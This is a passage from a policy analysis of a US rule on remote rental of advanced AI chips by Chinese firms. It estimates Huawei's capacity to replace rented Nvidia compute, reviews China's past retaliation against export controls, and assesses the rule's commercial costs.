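Location checks would do very little about remote rental. A chip in Johor reports the same location whether it is training a model for a company in Shenzhen or is rented to a Malaysian bank. Location data could still help enforce the remote access rule in limited ways. It could confirm how many chips an operator has at a site, which limits how much computing the operator can rent to Chinese customers from that site, and it could reveal that an operator had moved chips to a site its licence did not cover. BIS would still have to learn the tenant's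 identity from the operator.

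## Whether restriction speeds up Chinese chips or brings retaliation

Many opponents of restriction predict that Chinese companies will switch to Chinese chips if they can no longer rent Nvidia's, and that data centers in Malaysia or Indonesia will switch too in order to keep them as customers. Those orders would then fund better Chinese chips. Tan adds that a foreign data center might choose Chinese equipment just to avoid the cost of checking every customer under American rules.

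### What Chinese makers can supply

The prediction depends on Chinese makers having chips to spare. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, the largest of them, planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives:

TPP = 800 × 16 = 12,800

12,800 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 0.81 of an H100

600,000 × 0.81 ≈ 485,000 H100-equivalents

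The table shows how many 910Cs it would take to replace the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad or plan to rent.

| Rented capacity | H100-equivalents | 910Cs needed | Share of Huawei's 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia | 82,000 | 101,000 | 17% |
| The four deals that reporters have described in detail | 137,000 | 169,000 | 28% |
| King's lower bound for all rentals | 670,000 | 829,000 | 138% |
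| ChinaTalk's middle estimate for all rentals | 1,026,000 | 1,269,000 | 212% |

Huawei could replace any one of the known clusters, but only with chips that would otherwise go to customers in China. Replacing all the rentals would take one to two years of its planned output. Smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon add to the supply, but Huawei may have made fewer chips than it planned.

The factories that make the processors are probably not the tightest limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 wafers of advanced chips a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If SMIC used all that capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. Huawei's plan needs only 1.2 million working dies, two for each 910C. Phone chips take up much of the capacity and many dies fail,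 but the remaining capacity is still far more than the plan needs.

High-bandwidth memory is harder to get. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so 600,000 chips need 4.8 million. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the world's supply, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled memory before then, but those stockpiles will run out. CXMT, the Chinese company trying to replace the imports, started years behind. Huawei has also announced its own memory for its newer chips.

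Very little of this output is likely to reach Southeast Asian data centers soon. Tan writes that Chinese providers face a "severe near-term shortage" of domestic AI chips for export. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement a day later. Even if all 3,000 were 910Cs, they would have about 3% of the computing power of ByteDance's planned cluster.

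BIS has also made Huawei's chips risky to use abroad. It warned the same month that using them anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A Malaysian operator that installed them could lose its supply of Nvidia chips.

### One year and five years

So restriction cannot add much to Chinese chip output within a year. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, new orders only lengthen the queue. A developer that loses its cluster in Johor could also turn to data centers in the United States, or to several unconnected providers that each stay below the remote access rule's limit. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Running models would also fit more easily under the rule's limit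 than training them.

Software also slows the switch to Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, with Huawei engineers on site to help, but had gone back to Nvidia's.

The prediction that restriction will speed up Chinese chips is more plausible over five years. Steady orders can finance new factories, and hard-to-use software improves when capable customers have to use it. Alibaba and ByteDance employ some of China's best AI engineers, and until now they could train their leading models on rented Nvidia chips abroad. If they had to train on Huawei's chips, their engineers would fix problems that had put off other users.

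Much of that growth would happen anyway. Before the remote access rule existed, SemiAnalysis already expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, 78% more than at the end of 2025. SMIC would also still be limited because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. He may be right, but Huawei could still win over many Chinese customers with chips that are worse than Nvidia's but good enough. *Escape Velocity* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, describes a large supply of usable Chinese chips as the biggest single threat to Nvidia's dominance. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to warn that restrictions might bring such chips sooner, though the warning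 could still be correct.

### Beijing already favours its own chips

Supporters of restriction reply that Beijing is pushing companies to use Chinese chips whatever Washington does. They can point to Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip since the January 2026 rule on sales to China.

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, while Nvidia was said to have 700,000 in stock. The Chinese government was much less keen on the chips. Reuters reported that month that customs officials had told agents they could not enter the country, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand. By May, Tan was calling the official response "lukewarm", writing that Beijing was requiring technology companies to use more Chinese chips and was reportedly considering its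 own import restrictions.

This weakens the claim that American restrictions are what drives China to make its own chips. But the companies' orders show that they would still choose Nvidia if they could, and renting abroad let them use Nvidia chips without importing them. Tan suggests that remote access is one reason Beijing felt it could be selective about imports. The November rule blocks some of that access, so it pushes Chinese companies toward domestic chips, as Beijing's own policy does.

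Beijing could also respond by letting in more H200s. The 700,000 that Nvidia reportedly had in stock would roughly match King's lower bound for the computing power of all Chinese rentals. Chinese companies would then replace rented American chips with ones they owned, over which the United States has less control.

### The rare-earth dispute of 2025

The best evidence on retaliation comes from the autumn of 2025. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which covers listed companies' subsidiaries. Ten days later China's commerce ministry announced new export controls, according to the Chinese trade scholar Cui in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The most important covered rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, by Tan's figure, and American weapons makers depend on them.

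Some of the controls took effect immediately. Others were due to take effect on 8 November, and those covering goods made outside China were due to follow on 1 December, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

Trump and Xi agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, before most of the controls took effect. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and cut a tariff, and China suspended the October controls. When the US suspension began, China's commerce ministry welcomed it and said the two sides would keep discussing what should follow, according to MLex's *China welcomes US pause on export-control 'affiliates rule,' seeks further talks* (2025).

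A ministry spokesman presented China's controls as a response to the American rule and to the risk of diversion. China also borrowed from BIS in writing them. Mondaq describes a Chinese "50% Rule" for the subsidiaries of listed companies, and Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* points out that the thresholds for sensitive chips were almost identical to American ones.

The tariffs of the same year make it hard to tell how much the Affiliates Rule contributed to China's October export controls. China first restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so it did not need a new chip control to prompt such restrictions. The October controls were also so elaborate that China had probably been preparing them for longer than the ten days since the rule. The rule may have determined when China acted and some of the controls'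 content, while the tariffs supplied much of the motive. Trump's threat of a further 100% tariff cannot have been a cause, because he made it on 10 October, after China had acted.

The cause of China's retaliation is easier to identify in an earlier case. In December 2024, before Trump returned to office, the United States tightened its chip controls. Within a day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and solar equipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S., China Escalate High-Tech Trade War* calls the ban "an apparent response". Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs* describes it as a marked change after two years of restraint. A chip control can therefore provoke a minerals ban without a tariff war, although this ban was much narrower than China's October 2025 controls.

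### How the response varies

In 2026 China answered some American measures with words and others with restrictions.

| American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls, December 2024 | Ban on exports of three metals to the US |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Broad controls on rare earths, later suspended |
| Guidance on chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign units, May 2026 | Verbal protest |
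| Additions to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, June 2026 | Export restrictions on 10 US companies and a procurement ban on 46 |
| Restrictions on goods from cotton to drones, 2026 | Tighter controls on drone parts, and measures against seven US organisations |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures |

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the protest over the May guidance in *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) and the drone controls in *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

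China's response to the Pentagon list suggests that a ban on military-linked customers could also bring retaliation. The list mostly limits the Pentagon's own purchases, yet China still retaliated. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (Kok, 2026) reports that China's targets included MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer. Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling Lists* describes the immediate commercial effect as limited and the pattern as the greater concern.

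Providers could also face retaliation. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out foreign restrictions against them, so Tencent might be able to sue a Japanese provider in a Chinese court for dropping it to satisfy BIS. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) describes two decrees this year that widened China's powers to take countermeasures.

### Since the remote access rule

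BIS announced the remote access rule on Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. On Tuesday China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way". But the ministry also asked for consultation. It considered the rule a departure from what the two presidents had already agreed.

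The rule took effect on the day of the summit, but neither president let it disrupt the meeting. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China's official account of the summit did not mention chip controls. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Trump appeared to want to keep the most advanced chips from China but let American companies keep selling weaker ones. An economist quoted in that article thinks Beijing blames the latest restrictions on divisions within the administration, and so has reason to protect its relationship with the president.

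China then passed up an easy chance to retaliate. In November 2025 it had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. It could have restored the ban by doing nothing, but on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on supplying American military users stayed in place.

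A Chinese government researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill". But this suspension lasts two months, while the previous one lasted a year. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said the new end date roughly matches the end of the trade truce on 10 January. Trump and Xi are expected to discuss renewing the truce at a summit in Miami in December.

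China may still retaliate against the rule. Existing services can run without a licence until 17 February, so the largest customers may not lose access until after the truce and the minerals suspension have come up for renewal. Retaliation could also be hard to recognise. AsiaOne reports that rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war, and China could slow export approvals further without linking the delay to chips.

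### What the business is worth

Nobody has published the total value of Chinese rental contracts, but Tencent's price of $80,000 for each B200 in Japan gives a rough guide once converted to H100-equivalents:

$80,000 ÷ 2.27 ≈ $35,200 per H100-equivalent

670,000 × $35,200 ≈ $24 billion

1,026,000 × $35,200 ≈ $36 billion

These totals are for whole contracts, not single years, and they are probably too high because older chips rent for less. They also include business the rule does not cover, such as rentals in the United States, recommender systems and small clusters.

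SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At Tencent's price, that would be about 157,000 B200s. SemiAnalysis sells chip-industry data to investors and companies, so it benefits from attention to its figures, but it has no obvious reason to inflate this one. Some of the delayed business may resume once BIS grants licences.

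*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the same firm, describes who is bearing the losses. It cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro cannot deliver servers customers have already ordered, and that banks have put loans on hold. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The article also gives a figure of at least $11 billion for 2026, based on trade statistics for servers, many of them going directly into China. That figure excludes chips that stay in Malaysia for rental, so it should not be added to the $12.58 billion.

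Part of the damage began before the rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported on 7 November that Nvidia was requiring data center customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. One industry response was "It will definitely hurt business." Cloud providers have an interest in saying so, but a company that built a data center for a single Chinese tenant has good reason to worry, because it can resell the chips but can't move the building or its power supply.

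Nvidia's own loss is harder to establish. Its best-documented loss from export controls is the $4.5 billion charge it took in 2025, after Washington required a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia may find other buyers for chips it cannot send to Malaysia, because demand for its best models exceeds supply. The Institute for Progress argues that making H200s for China already uses up capacity that could produce B200s. While that shortage lasts, Nvidia may lose few sales because of the rule, and the losses will fall mainly on data center operators in Southeast Asia and their lenders.
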